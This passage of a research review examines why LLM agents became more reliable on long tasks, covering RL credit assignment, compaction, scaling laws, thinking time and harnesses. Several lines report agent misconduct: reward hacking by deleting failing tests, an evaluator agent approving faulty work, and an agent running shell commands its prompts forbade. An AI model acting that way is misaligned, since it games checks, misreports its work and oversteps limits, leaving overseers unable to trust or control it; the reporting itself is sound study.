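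Another approach is to train a critic, a second network that estimates the final reward from the context so far. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.6 when the agent opens the right file, that action can get credit of 0.2 before any tests run. In general, if *V* is the critic's estimate and *r* any reward received along the way, the credit for a step is

*δ* = *r* + *V*(after) − *V*(before)

Full methods also add some of the later changes in the critic's estimate. Only training uses the critic, so the agent that users receive has the same architecture as before. However, the critic is another network to train and run, and poor estimates can misdirect training. In the LOOP experiments, a method with a critic solved only 50.8% of standard tasks and trained less stably than the group methods.

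### Learning what to keep

Training on rollouts longer than the context window requires compaction, which replaces earlier steps with a summary. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses RL to improve how the model writes these summaries. When about 10,000 tokens remain in the window, the model summarizes its work and continues with only the summary and its two latest steps. Training then applies the final reward to the summary's tokens as well as the action tokens.

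The quality of the summary matters a good deal. When the same agent did the repairs, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on which of three models wrote the summaries.

Li and colleagues run one rollout per task and rely on a critic. They don't use groups because rollouts with several compactions can take much longer than others, and the whole group would have to wait for the slowest. They start the critic as a copy of the agent's model, train it for 50 rounds before RL begins, and then update it twice for each update to the agent. The poor result with a critic in the LOOP experiments may therefore be due more to the difficulty of training critics than to a general weakness of critics.

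Compaction also splits a rollout into separate pieces for training. If each piece ended with the final reward, actions from early in the task would appear much closer to the outcome than they were. Li and colleagues correct for this by reducing the credit according to how many tokens the model wrote afterwards.

Their training raised GLM-4.5-Air's score on SWE-bench Verified to 66.4%, 6.6 points above the same model using compaction without this training. The Chinese company Z.AI has since used the method to train its much larger GLM-5.2. *RECAP* (2026) argues that the final reward is still too indirect a measure of a single summary, because the summary's effect depends on many later actions. It adds a separate signal for each compaction.

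### Slow rollouts, shortcuts and unfamiliar environments

CANOPY needed 259,200 rollouts on AppWorld. Its 90 rounds took 42 hours on 64 processors, an average of 28 minutes each. If every rollout took 12 hours, the minimum in EdgeBench, 90 rounds in sequence would take 45 days.

Developers can reduce the waiting by training on finished rollouts while others continue, but some of the data then comes from an older version of the model. Chengxi Taylor, who founded the company General Reasoning with Ross Taylor, says in the same talk that a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable in their experience. Other evidence on old data is mixed. Pu and colleagues' score fell by 17.4 points when they split each batch of rollouts into two successive updates, though this also made each update noisier. LOOP reused rollouts for several updates and still beat the methods that didn't. With a critic,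 training can also begin before a rollout ends.

Training also reinforces unwanted behavior if it earns a reward. If an agent deletes a failing test and the reward depends only on the remaining tests, training makes the deletion more likely. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* reports that agents trained on checkable rewards still learn shortcuts that satisfy the final check. AppWorld's tests reduce the problem by also checking that the agent changed nothing it shouldn't have, but such a check is much harder to write for a month of open-ended work.

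Skills learned in one environment often fail to carry over to another. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately in each of five environments, including a web shop, a search task and a simulated household. Its score rose by an average of 41 points in the training environment, but by only about 3 in the others. Training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered its score in the web shop from 28.6% to 10.3%. Skills carried over much better between tasks in the same environment. Training only on the web shop's easy tasks raised the model's score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

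Transfer was weaker when the agent needed different background knowledge or had to observe and act differently. This fits the LOOP results, where the agent improved on tasks with new apps but still operated them by writing Python code. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that transfer also depends on the training environment, particularly how much information it presents and how much planning it requires. These experiments used small models and few environments. Xi, Guo and colleagues got better overall results by training in several environments, so a leading developer with hundreds may see much more transfer.

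Strong coding agents can still do badly on other kinds of long tasks. In General Reasoning's KellyBench, agents build forecasting models and bet on a simulated season of Premier League football. All the leading models in the results shown at the talk lost money on average. Chengxi Taylor attributes this partly to the industry's focus on coding and other procedural tasks.

### Lambert's doubts about very long rollouts

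Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubted in mid-2025 that RL would work on much longer tasks. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, he put the training rollouts of the time at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and the ones people were proposing at 1 million to 100 million. He expected sparser rewards to make credit harder to assign and hidden shortcuts more likely. He also noted that harder problems are less feasible to attempt many times in parallel. A developer can restart a login repair 16 times from the same point, but not six months of work at a company. Lambert was only slightly pessimistic, and his reason for pessimism was that the research was coming to resemble complex robotics, where end-to-end RL training isn't the leading method. He acknowledged that simple methods had won out on mathematics and code, but he wasn't sure they would work at all on much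 longer tasks.

He suspected that developers weren't training models on whole long jobs. He read OpenAI's description of Deep Research, an agent that writes research reports, to mean that RL made the model more reliable at the individual tasks within a job, while prompting and longer runs let it complete the whole job.

Since then, the training rollouts described in published work have become longer, but they haven't reached the lengths at which he doubted RL would work. CANOPY's rollouts on AppWorld stop at about 32,000 tokens. CompactionRL allows up to four context windows of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens each, for a maximum of 320,000 tokens. Meanwhile, the time horizons METR measures grew several times longer. Leading developers have published little about how long their training rollouts are, so we can't tell from the rise in horizons whether RL works on very long rollouts or whether training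 on shorter ones carries over to longer tasks.

In the smaller experiments, some of what models learned on shorter tasks carried over to longer ones. After training on chains of up to five problems, Motwani and colleagues' model solved 2.2% of chains of eight, compared with none before. CANOPY's agent trained with a limit of 50 turns, and doubling that limit and nearly doubling the context raised its score on the harder AppWorld tasks from 54.6% to 66.1%. But training on single problems gave almost no improvement on chains. If Lambert is right that developers train on parts of a job, those parts probably have to be long enough for the model to practise relying on its own earlier results.

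## What pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking time each contributed

The best way to measure how much each factor contributed to the improvement would be to train several versions of one model, each without a different factor, and compare the tasks they can complete. Leading developers could do this, at least on a small scale, but they publish very few such comparisons. Outsiders have to compare released models, which differ in size, data, training and thinking time all at once.

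Even a perfect experiment might not let us assign each ingredient a fixed share of the improvement. Suppose a model leaves an unrepaired mistake at 2% of its steps, which gives it a 50% horizon of 34 steps. Better pretraining or RL alone would halve that rate, but both together would cut it to a tenth, because a better pretrained model learns more from RL. The horizon would be 69 steps with either one and 346 with both. Pretraining therefore adds 35 steps if we count it before RL and 277 if we count it after.

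### Scaling laws for pretraining and RL

A scaling law for pretraining relates a network's loss to the resources that went into training it. The loss measures how badly the network predicts text: it is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. In the form that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind made standard in 2022,

*L* = *E* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

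Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate the other constants from many training runs. Both exponents are roughly 0.3, so multiplying *N* by ten roughly halves the second term, and multiplying *D* by ten roughly halves the third. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to *N* times *D*, so doing both takes about 100 times as much compute.

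The scaling law forecasts loss well, but it doesn't predict how often an agent leaves mistakes unrepaired. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens don't determine whether a repair succeeds. Direct tests, such as Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, give better evidence that model size improves reliability.

For RL, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found a curve that levels off. If *R* is the share of test problems a model solves after an amount *C* of RL compute, then

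*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

The model's performance starts at *R*₀ and approaches the ceiling *A*. *M* is the compute at which it has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. In one set of runs *B* was about 2, which means that nine times as much compute takes a model from 10% of its eventual gain to 90%. After that, more training on the same problems improves performance only slightly.

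Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first half of an RL run that used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion weights, and it closely predicted the second half. The problems were in mathematics, with some code in a separate run, and the model answered each in a single turn. They leave agents to future work, so RL on long tasks may not follow the same curve.

Besides RL compute, the ceiling depended on the pretrained model, how much room it had to think, and details of the software. Llama 4 Scout, a far larger model, overtook the small one using a sixth as much RL compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

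### Ord's case for thinking time

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argues that most of the apparent benefit of RL comes from letting models think for longer. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model trained with RL to reason, with an earlier Claude release that he took to be its starting point. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and read off what it would have scored if it had written only as many tokens as the older model. The gap between the two models at that length is the benefit of RL alone. The rest of the gain came with longer answers, up to 30 times as long on one benchmark.

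| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to attribute about half of the gain to RL. They compared the models with thinking switched off, but the newer model still wrote about twice as much as the older one, so their estimate for RL includes some of the benefit of writing more.

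Ord's method counts the gain from RL first and the gain from thinking second. The older model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens, because RL taught its successor to use them, as Ord says. The table therefore shows that most of the improvement comes through longer thinking, but not that it would have come without RL. The distinction matters most for cost, since a developer pays for training once but thinking tokens add a cost every time the model runs.

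Ord also claims that RL itself improves models very slowly as compute increases. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to raise the score from 20% to 80%. The training curve for o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, fits this rate reasonably well. Moving from one GPT generation to the next took about 100 times as much pretraining compute, and Ord estimates that achieving the same improvement through RL would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

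RL still looked worth scaling because it began with so little compute. If a developer raises RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only about 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached equal compute in July 2025. Ord expected the other leading developers to get perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL before it added heavily to their total compute.

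In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, so Ord had to infer the scale from a few points, and the slope also depends on the training method. Epoch AI notes that Khatri and colleagues' method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO on comparable tests. In Khatri and colleagues' formula, with a starting score of zero and a ceiling of 100%, Ord's rule would correspond to a *B* of about 0.3, far below the 2 they measured. Their curve describes one small model trained on one set of problems, so it can't refute an estimate for much larger training runs. But it suggests that Ord's rule describes OpenAI's training in 2024 and early 2025 better than it describes RL in general.

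The cost of thinking has also fallen. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to solve the same share, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, but warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline.

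Ord's split is even harder to apply to agents. Almost everything a model writes before answering an exam question is thinking, but in a long repair, many of the tokens are commands and edits that the job requires of any model. Epoch AI adds that RL made some tasks possible, including many of METR's, that models could not do before with any amount of extra computation at run time. The table's shares for thinking time are probably too high for agent tasks.

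### What models can do without writing

Researchers can also estimate the effect of thinking by testing models without it. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff had 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, answer questions from 43 benchmarks without first writing out their reasoning, which is called a chain of thought (CoT). They estimated time horizons much as METR does. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. Horizons without written reasoning had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a confidence interval of 167 to 691 days.

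This gives a rough way to divide up the rise in METR's figures. Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew from 5 minutes to about 12 hours, or 7.2 doublings in 21 months. At one doubling every 373 days, ability without written reasoning would have doubled 1.7 times in that period. That is about a quarter of the rise on a logarithmic scale, and the other three-quarters would come from everything a model does by writing. The interval is wide, so the share from writing could be anywhere from 47% to 87%.

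Thinking tokens don't account for all of that remainder, because it also includes learning to use tools, react to results and recover from mistakes. GPT-4o could also write out its reasoning, though less productively. The two measurements also use different tasks, since most of the benchmarks in the study are sets of short questions. I would treat three-quarters as an upper estimate of thinking's share. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

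Newer results may change the picture of how much each factor contributed. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from September 2026, put that model's horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The original study had projected about seven minutes by 2028. The new estimate is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the follow-up's 37 benchmarks, leaving too few failures to fit a curve. Without adjustment, the short-answer tests gave 2.5 hours. The follow-up got 19 minutes by adding ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assuming that Astra would fail them all, and 9 minutes by dropping the benchmarks it had mastered.

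The scores themselves are less uncertain. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 39% of a set of competition mathematics problems and Astra solved 77%. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the score rose from 28% to 92%. Epoch AI had noted earlier that gains in solving problems without written reasoning don't seem to come from RL. If that holds for Astra, pretraining, model size or a change in the network contributed more in 2026 than in the two years before. That would also cast some doubt on Ord's view in October 2025 that pretraining scaling had stalled.

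Astra's results also suggest that thinking tokens may help partly by giving the network more time to compute. Astra still wrote no reasoning when the prompt ended with a meaningless count from 1 to 500, but its mathematics score rose by another 12 points.

### New ability or more dependable ability

The usual test of whether RL teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones dependable is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt,

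pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If RL raises its success rate per attempt to 80%, the model is 40 times more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 rises only from 87% to nearly 100%.

Yue and colleagues applied this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) and concluded that the base model (the model before RL) could already produce every line of reasoning the trained models used. They also found problems that the base model could sometimes solve and the trained model could not, so RL had narrowed what the model tried.

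Later studies of agents found evidence that RL can extend what the base model can do. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts and the number of times an agent could interact with its environment. With tool use, the gap between the RL-trained agent and the weaker base model widened as attempts increased, whereas Yue and colleagues' result suggests it should close. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that training over several turns took agents beyond what the base model achieved with repeated attempts. The question remains open, however, and a survey, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), still describes the limits of the base model as "largely unbreached", which it attributes to sparse rewards and the vast number of possible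 actions.

Zhai and Shao's explanation is that agents learn to combine actions into strategies that a base model can't reach through repeated attempts. Compounding errors may also explain some of the disagreement. Suppose a base model makes a fatal mistake at 10% of steps. It then completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, so a test with a practical number of attempts would be unlikely to record a success. If RL lowers the rate to 1%, the agent succeeds 37% of the time. This improvement would look like a new ability under pass@*k*, even though RL only made the agent more consistent at choosing actions it already usually chose. On long tasks, whether RL appears to add an ability or make an existing one more reliable therefore depends partly on how many attempts the tester runs.

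The pessimistic reading of RL is therefore enough to explain a large rise in reliability, because a user who delegates a repair normally gets one attempt. If RL only raises the chance of the right action at each step from 97% to 99.9%, the 50% horizon grows from 23 steps to 693. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* similarly attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

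But the two readings lead to different forecasts. If RL can only sharpen what pretraining provides, no amount of it will enable a model to do a task that needs an action the base model never takes. Progress on such tasks would have to come from better pretraining or some other source of the missing action.

### Was the faster trend a one-time gain?

If RL caused the faster growth in horizons since 2024, Ord's argument about how much compute RL needs implies that growth should slow. If a developer's total training compute grows fourfold a year and RL's share of it rises from 1% to 50% in two years, RL compute grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. Once the share stops rising, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total, fourfold a year. If each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same improvement, RL's contribution to yearly progress drops by nearly 60%.

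In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt noted that large increases in RL had produced no very large jumps, as would be expected if RL scales as slowly as Ord argues. He also thought the year's data fitted a single bump when o3 came out in April, followed by growth closer to the historical rate. He believed GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model, which suggested that OpenAI saw weaker returns from pretraining than from RL. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years.

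Time horizons grew faster than that in 2026. Over the 15 months from GPT-5's release to November 2026, a doubling time of 170 days would have multiplied the horizon by about 6. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimate would have multiplied it by about 18. The comparison is approximate because METR measured the later models on harder tasks, but I see no sign in these figures that the slowdown began when predicted.

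That is stronger evidence against Ord's forecast than against his arithmetic. Cheap growth in RL may have ended as he expected, while another source of progress replaced it. Or RL may have had more room to grow than he thought, because developers found better methods and applied it to new kinds of task. We would need developers' figures for RL compute to tell which happened, and they rarely release them.

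### Data, algorithms and AI research

METR has seen some of those figures. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

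The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The estimated speed-up falls from about 2 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. The finding also concerns only the acceleration and doesn't show how much of the underlying growth still comes from compute.

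AI assistance can make agents more reliable only by improving data, training methods, networks or harnesses. METR's result therefore implies that more of the recent improvement came from better ideas, and less from bigger training runs, than a pure scaling explanation would suggest.

Some of those ideas concern data. Epoch AI thinks RL has become considerably more efficient since o3, largely because training tasks are better and more varied. The survey of RL for agents reports that transcripts of real tool use prepare a model for RL much better than transcripts assembled from separate parts, and that varied data improves results markedly. CANOPY's scores fell when its developers left the hardest tasks out of training. But developers usually run more rollouts when they buy new environments, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of a gain comes from data and how much from RL compute.

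METR's 80% figure has drawn a specific objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need computers to test their ideas, and that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more. This R&D compute pays for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

speed of progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

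Labor here includes work done by AI. If AI doubles the labor and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by 46%. Doubling the speed of progress takes either 3.5 times as much labor or twice as much of both inputs. When both inputs double, labor accounts for only 55% of the gain, and any growth in human staff reduces AI's share further. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half and says this result doesn't depend on the particular equation used.

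Direct estimates of how much AI helps researchers are still rough. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming a line of code is still worth as much as it was. Some of his colleagues disagree.

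John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave Patel a reason why research output has grown so much less than code output. A model can write far more code than a person, he said, but the pace of the work is then limited by whatever the model does worst, such as judgment or checking its own results.

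## Changes in memory, tools and attention

The scaling explanation is that larger models and more RL made agents reliable on long tasks. But between 2024 and 2026, developers also rewrote the software around their models, and some changed the network's architecture. If those changes caused much of the improvement, agents could have become more reliable without a comparable fall in the model's own error rate.

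### What survives a full context

Suppose the login repair grows into a rewrite that fills the context window several times. Each time, compaction replaces the older messages with the model's own summary of what it has found, which files it has changed and what it was about to do. In *AutoCompact* (2026), the original task stays in the context unchanged and only the history is summarized. The agent also chooses when to compact, for example after finding the cause of a fault and before starting the repair. The researchers used RL to train it both to code and to compact, and its pass rate fell when they ignored its requests to compact.

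The summary that replaces earlier context during compaction can leave out something important. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) examines a real session in which a coding agent had settled on a way to do exactly what the user had asked. The decision was lost in compaction, and the agent then behaved differently. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) put Claude Haiku 4.5 through more than a hundred compactions with no separate memory. The harness restored files and reread the project's instructions, but not what the agent had learned only in conversation. Near the end, the agent began searching the harness's log files for the missing facts, using shell commands that every prompt had forbidden.

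Files are a safer place to keep what later sessions will need. AI Engineer (2026) describes a method in which a first agent turns a request for an app, such as a Slack clone, into a list of features, a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores successive versions of the code. Each feature has a flag that records whether it passes its tests. Each later session starts with an empty context, reads these files, works on one unfinished feature and updates the files before it stops.

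Anthropic calls such a fresh start a context reset. Its engineers needed resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because, even with compaction, the model tended to wrap up its work early as its context filled. But a reset works only if the files contain enough information for the next session to continue. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a way to reduce the risk of losing necessary details. The harness keeps the complete log outside the context, and the model can retrieve any part of it later.

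### Checks and divided work

The easiest way for an agent to check its work is to read the output of a tool, such as the failing tests in the login repair. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5,778 runs by three open models on software tasks. Agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, after controlling for harness, programming language and length of run. This is a correlation, and agents may find it easier to test work that is going well.

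When no test covers the work, a harness can use a second agent as the judge. Anthropic's engineers built a harness with a planner that expands a short request into a specification, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator that clicks through the running program as a user would. The generator and evaluator first agree on what counts as finished, and they communicate through files. From a one-sentence request for a video-game maker, Claude Opus 4.5 on its own produced a program whose games did not respond to the player. With the three-agent harness, the games were playable, but the run cost more than 20 times as much. The engineers had to adjust the evaluator several times beforehand because it found real faults and then approved the work anyway.

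A sub-agent is another run of the model with its own context. The main agent can give it a limited job, such as searching a large body of code, and receive only the answer, so the search doesn't fill the main context. Claude Code starts sub-agents when the main agent requests them. Triframe, one of METR's two usual harnesses, uses them at every step. One advises on strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

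### The same model in different harnesses

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that Claude Code and Codex produced much of the real-world improvement in late 2025, and that METR's chart doesn't show it because METR uses simpler harnesses. METR (2026) tested whether the choice of harness matters. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct, a bare loop of action and result, in 50.7% of random resamplings of the data. With GPT-5, Codex beat the Triframe harness in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

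METR found similarly small differences when it moved its tests from Vivaria, its own platform, to Inspect, an open-source one. These are the 50% horizons on its original tasks:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

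GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on Vivaria, probably because the prompts and harness differed. But results on the two platforms differ by at most a factor of about 1.5, while the horizon in either column grows more than thirtyfold from the first row to the last.

In a much broader comparison, the model also mattered more than the harness. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a common harness and in its developer's own. The gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. That ratio depends on the models tested, which ranged from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. The harness would matter relatively more among models of similar strength.

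Other experiments showed large effects. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split the work among three roles. A manager keeps a record of the task and assigns one piece at a time. An executor does that piece in a fresh context. An auditor, which can inspect files and screens but not change them, then reports what the executor actually did. Only the record and the audit reports carry over to the next round. The same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, filled all three roles.

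| Benchmark | Success without it | Success with it | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (screen and command line together) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work) | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many output tokens |

In one WeaveBench task, the ordinary agent noticed that a dialog box had stopped responding, but then went back to it for more than 400 steps. LongHorizon-Harness recorded the failed attempt, and later executors collected the missing evidence another way. The OSWorld comparison is harder to interpret because LongHorizon-Harness also gave the agent a command line, which the baseline lacked.

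Ma and colleagues didn't remove the parts one at a time, so their results can't show whether the record, the fresh contexts or the audits helped most. *Push Your Agent* (2026) ran this kind of test on a different harness, using GPT-4.1 on 36 tasks that require an agent to keep finding items until it reaches a target. Blocking duplicate submissions did not raise the success rate above that of a verifier alone. A memory of which pages the agent had already searched raised it to 44.4%. The full harness, which also stored candidates and measured progress by what the verifier had accepted, reached 72.2%.

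### Why the results differ so much

The effect of changing harnesses depends partly on how well the weaker one suits the task. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness built for software work, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. A poorly matched harness can hide half or more of what a model can do. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues conclude from the same leaderboard that asking which harness someone is running sometimes makes nearly as much sense as asking which model. The choice hardly mattered when METR compared harnesses that were all adequate for its tasks.

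The model's own ability matters too. When Anthropic's engineers moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, the model largely stopped wrapping up early, and the context resets became "dead weight". With Opus 4.6 they also stopped dividing the work into short sprints. They kept the evaluator, but it helped only on parts of the job that the model couldn't yet do reliably alone. Dan and colleagues' results fit this account. Across three harnesses, GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7, while the weaker Inkling's varied by 7.5. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% of the tasks in any harness, so a better harness could add little. In *Gamma* (2026), a test of memory in robot control, the harness added 25.1 points for a model with 0.8 billion weights and 14.8 for one with 9 billion.

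Strong models can still benefit from a better harness when the task is hard enough. LongHorizon-Harness raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 20.6% to 35.3% on 34 OSWorld tasks, though here too the agent also got a command line. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the harness around one model added 11.0 points, about twice as much as changing the model inside a fixed harness. The models it compared were much closer in ability than GPT-4o and Opus 4.6.

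The compounding formula allows a comparison between these gains and the rise in horizons. If the number of steps stays the same, going from 51.8% to 80.7% requires the rate of unrepaired errors to fall about threefold. Going from 34% to 68% requires nearly the same reduction, while the Terminal-Bench gain requires a factor of only 1.4. At METR's latest growth rate, horizons take about six months to grow threefold, so a better harness can match about half a year of progress. That matters to a company choosing a harness, but it can't explain the hundredfold rise in horizons that METR measured mostly with simple harnesses.

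Harnesses may have contributed more to the reliability users noticed than to the time horizons METR measured. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas its tests run without anyone present. An interface that makes it easier to correct an agent early would help users without lengthening those horizons.

### A million steps without a mistake

Splitting a suitable task into parts and checking each one can help far more. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't use thinking tokens, to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. An agent working alone would have essentially no chance of finishing,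 even if it made only one error per thousand moves.

The MAKER system gives every move to a new agent, which sees only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The agent returns the next move and the resulting position. The software asks for several answers and accepts one when it has *k* more votes than any other. It throws out answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often come from confused reasoning.

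Let *p* be the probability that a vote is correct, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes agree. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer ahead by *k*. Swapping the correct and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and its probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times that of the first. This holds for every such pair, so it is also the ratio of wrong decisions to correct ones. The probability of getting all *s* steps right is then

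*P* = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

For a 95% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Error rate of a single vote | Lead required (*k*) | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |
| 50% or more | impossible | |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a lead of three, MAKER completed the puzzle without error. Most of the reduction in the error rate came from the harness rather than a better model.

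Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If each vote has a 40% chance of being correct and the wrong votes agree, requiring a three-vote lead selects the correct answer only 23% of the time. The formula also assumes independent errors, but in Mehta's test GPT-5 often repeated similar wrong repairs, which voting could have confirmed. Errors were not fully independent even in the puzzle, where one move took 18 rounds to decide.

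The method also needs a task that someone can divide in advance. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt, and the next agent can see everything else it needs from the position of the 20 disks. Debugging an unfamiliar system offers neither advantage. Each step depends on what earlier ones revealed, nobody knows how many steps there will be, and two good edits rarely match word for word. Planning research and designing a product have the same problems. Giving each agent a larger piece of the task doesn't solve them, because every step in the piece must be right for the agent's vote to count. At a 1% error rate, giving each agent 100 moves roughly doubles the expected cost of the puzzle, and giving it 1,000 multiplies the cost by more than 10,000.

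Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which includes finding the strategy. They also tried a version in which agents also vote on how to divide the problem, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. It is not yet known whether most important problems can be divided this way.

### Changes inside the network

Three changes to the transformer became common in the open models of 2025 and 2026. The oldest, the mixture of experts, predates the transformer itself. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the weights of each layer. A mixture of experts replaces a large part of the layer with many smaller networks, and a router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token, so the computation it needs for each token is much closer to that of a small model.

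A mixture-of-experts design mainly reduces computation, but a developer can use the saving to build a larger model, and size improved accuracy in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test. The three models in that test with more than 200 billion weights are all mixtures of experts. The test included no ordinary networks of the same size, so it gives no evidence that the design itself improves accuracy.

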